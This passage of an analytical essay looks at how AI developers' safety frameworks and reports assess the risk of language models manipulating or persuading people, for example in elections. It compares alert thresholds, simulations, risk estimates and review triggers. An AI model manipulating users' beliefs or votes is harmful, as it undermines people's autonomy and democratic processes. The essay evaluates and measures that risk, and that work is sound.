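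Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework still labels its manipulation level "exploratory". To reach it, a model must be able to cause additional harm "at severe scale" compared with a world without generative AI, but the framework gives no figure for this scale. Google DeepMind recommends only moderate security for such a model, because manipulation would cause harm relatively slowly and society could defend itself. It also acknowledges that its assessments often involve subjective analysis. An outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticizes the framework for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

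Google DeepMind chose the high-risk areas to test for Gemini 3 Pro by asking its own experts where severe harm was least remote. It found the model more manipulative than a baseline without generative AI, but not significantly more than earlier models, and below the "alert threshold" that would trigger a closer look. A fixed threshold matters because comparisons with earlier models can miss slow growth. Five successive increases of 8%, each too small to detect, would compound to 47%. The company has kept manipulation as a category, and its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes threat models and independent external testing for it. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) also covers harmful manipulation, as one of three dual-use capabilities.

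OpenAI, by contrast, dropped persuasion from its tracked categories in the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*. The first version, from 2023, had graded models on persuasion from low to critical. The company said it would deal with the risk through its rules on political campaigning and its investigations of misuse. The 2025 version defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A manipulated election might do serious harm without reaching either threshold.

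The Shanghai AI Laboratory's report is the closest of the four documents to a social simulation, since its voters are language models. But in it, Liu and colleagues treat a high success rate in persuading simulated voters as a sign of risk to society, without modelling how many real people would have such conversations or what effects those conversations would have. None of the four documents uses a simulated society to set a limit on manipulation.

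### Explicit estimates or expert judgement

Koessler and colleagues make a good argument that companies should use risk estimates when setting capability thresholds, despite the uncertainty, because any such threshold already implies some belief about how capability leads to harm. A developer that releases a chatbot with an effect of 0.36 SD because "people hardly ever discuss politics with it" is assuming low exposure. Writing that assumption down as "5%" adds no knowledge, but it lets an outsider ask for the logs and find out that the real figure is, say, 20%.

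Others consider false precision worse than an honest judgement. The margin of error tends to be dropped by the time a minister quotes a number from a technical report, as the dispute over the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's figure of 23,000 avoidable deaths showed. A precise number can also shield a company from scrutiny. If a developer reports a 0.3% chance of serious harm and the limit is 1%, the risk appears acceptable, even if a different value of R would have given 10%. People would be less likely to misread an expert panel that simply said it was worried.

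Google DeepMind's use of quantitative estimates varies by risk. For cyberattacks, it studied more than ten of the most damaging attacks of the past 15 years and had experts estimate what each phase had cost and how much of it AI could automate. For CBRN weapons, it calls its estimates of harm highly uncertain but uses them to decide which scenarios to prioritize. It doesn't try to quantify the harm from automated AI research, because the scenarios are abstract and have no historical data.

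Manipulation probably belongs with CBRN weapons in this respect. Experiments and past campaigns provide enough evidence to make an estimate worthwhile, but the result is too uncertain to serve as a limit. The method used for cyberattacks might work better here than simulating a society. Researchers could take a dozen known influence campaigns, estimate what it cost to write the messages, run the accounts and find an audience, and then estimate how much of each cost AI would remove. This would show which campaigns had become affordable but not whether they worked, and making an ineffective campaign cheaper might not make it more persuasive.

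Using a simulation's output to set a threshold invites the objection of false precision, but a developer can still publish the inputs. It can give its ranges for exposure, effect, decay and R, show which of them would change its decision, and say that it chose the threshold by judgement. Critics can then check those inputs, and the developer avoids pretending that a calculation with a 300-fold range produced the threshold.

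### Uses that need less evidence

A simulation that can't set a threshold may still be good enough for other decisions. Choosing what to measure next is the least demanding of these. As with CovidSim, it requires only input ranges that reflect the real uncertainty and several plausible rules for how people influence one another. The calculation above already gives a useful answer, which is to count relevant conversations first. A full simulation could test whether that answer holds under other rules, such as complex contagion. If it changes with the rule, the next experiment should distinguish between the rules.

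Before using a simulation to rank interventions, such as a warning label and a slower feed, a platform should check whether it picks the better option in past cases where both were tried. Random picks would get at least nine out of ten such comparisons right only about 1% of the time. Those cases must not have been used to tune the simulation or train the language model. The ranking should also stay the same when the language model is changed and when the campaign adapts. Few simulations have been tested on even one such comparison, so for now their rankings are mainly useful for choosing which interventions to try on people.

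Researchers can sometimes rule out an extreme outcome without estimating how persuasive an AI is. If only 2% of voters ever discuss an election with a chatbot, and each convinced voter directly convinces at most 0.5 others on average (R is at most 0.5), the chatbot can change at most 4% of votes, even if it converts everyone it talks to. This argument requires reliable upper limits, not best estimates, for R and for the number of exposed voters, including those who see the chatbot's text in posts and news stories. The bound fails if either limit is wrong, and it becomes useless as R approaches 1. A simulation can help by searching for ways influence could spread that would break the bound, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists.

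A simulation could also trigger a review, much as an alert threshold does. The company would respond to a worrying result with a human trial or a check of its logs, not with a ban. Suppose one in 20 new models is dangerously manipulative, and the simulation flags 80% of the dangerous models and 20% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, it would flag 40 dangerous and 190 safe ones. Only about one in six flagged models would be dangerous, which is far too few to justify withdrawing a product because it was flagged, but may be enough to justify a few weeks of testing. To know these rates, someone has to record what the reviews find and also review some models that the simulation didn't flag. The simulation in this example would miss 10 of the 50 dangerous models, so a company shouldn't skip human trials just because a model wasn't flagged.
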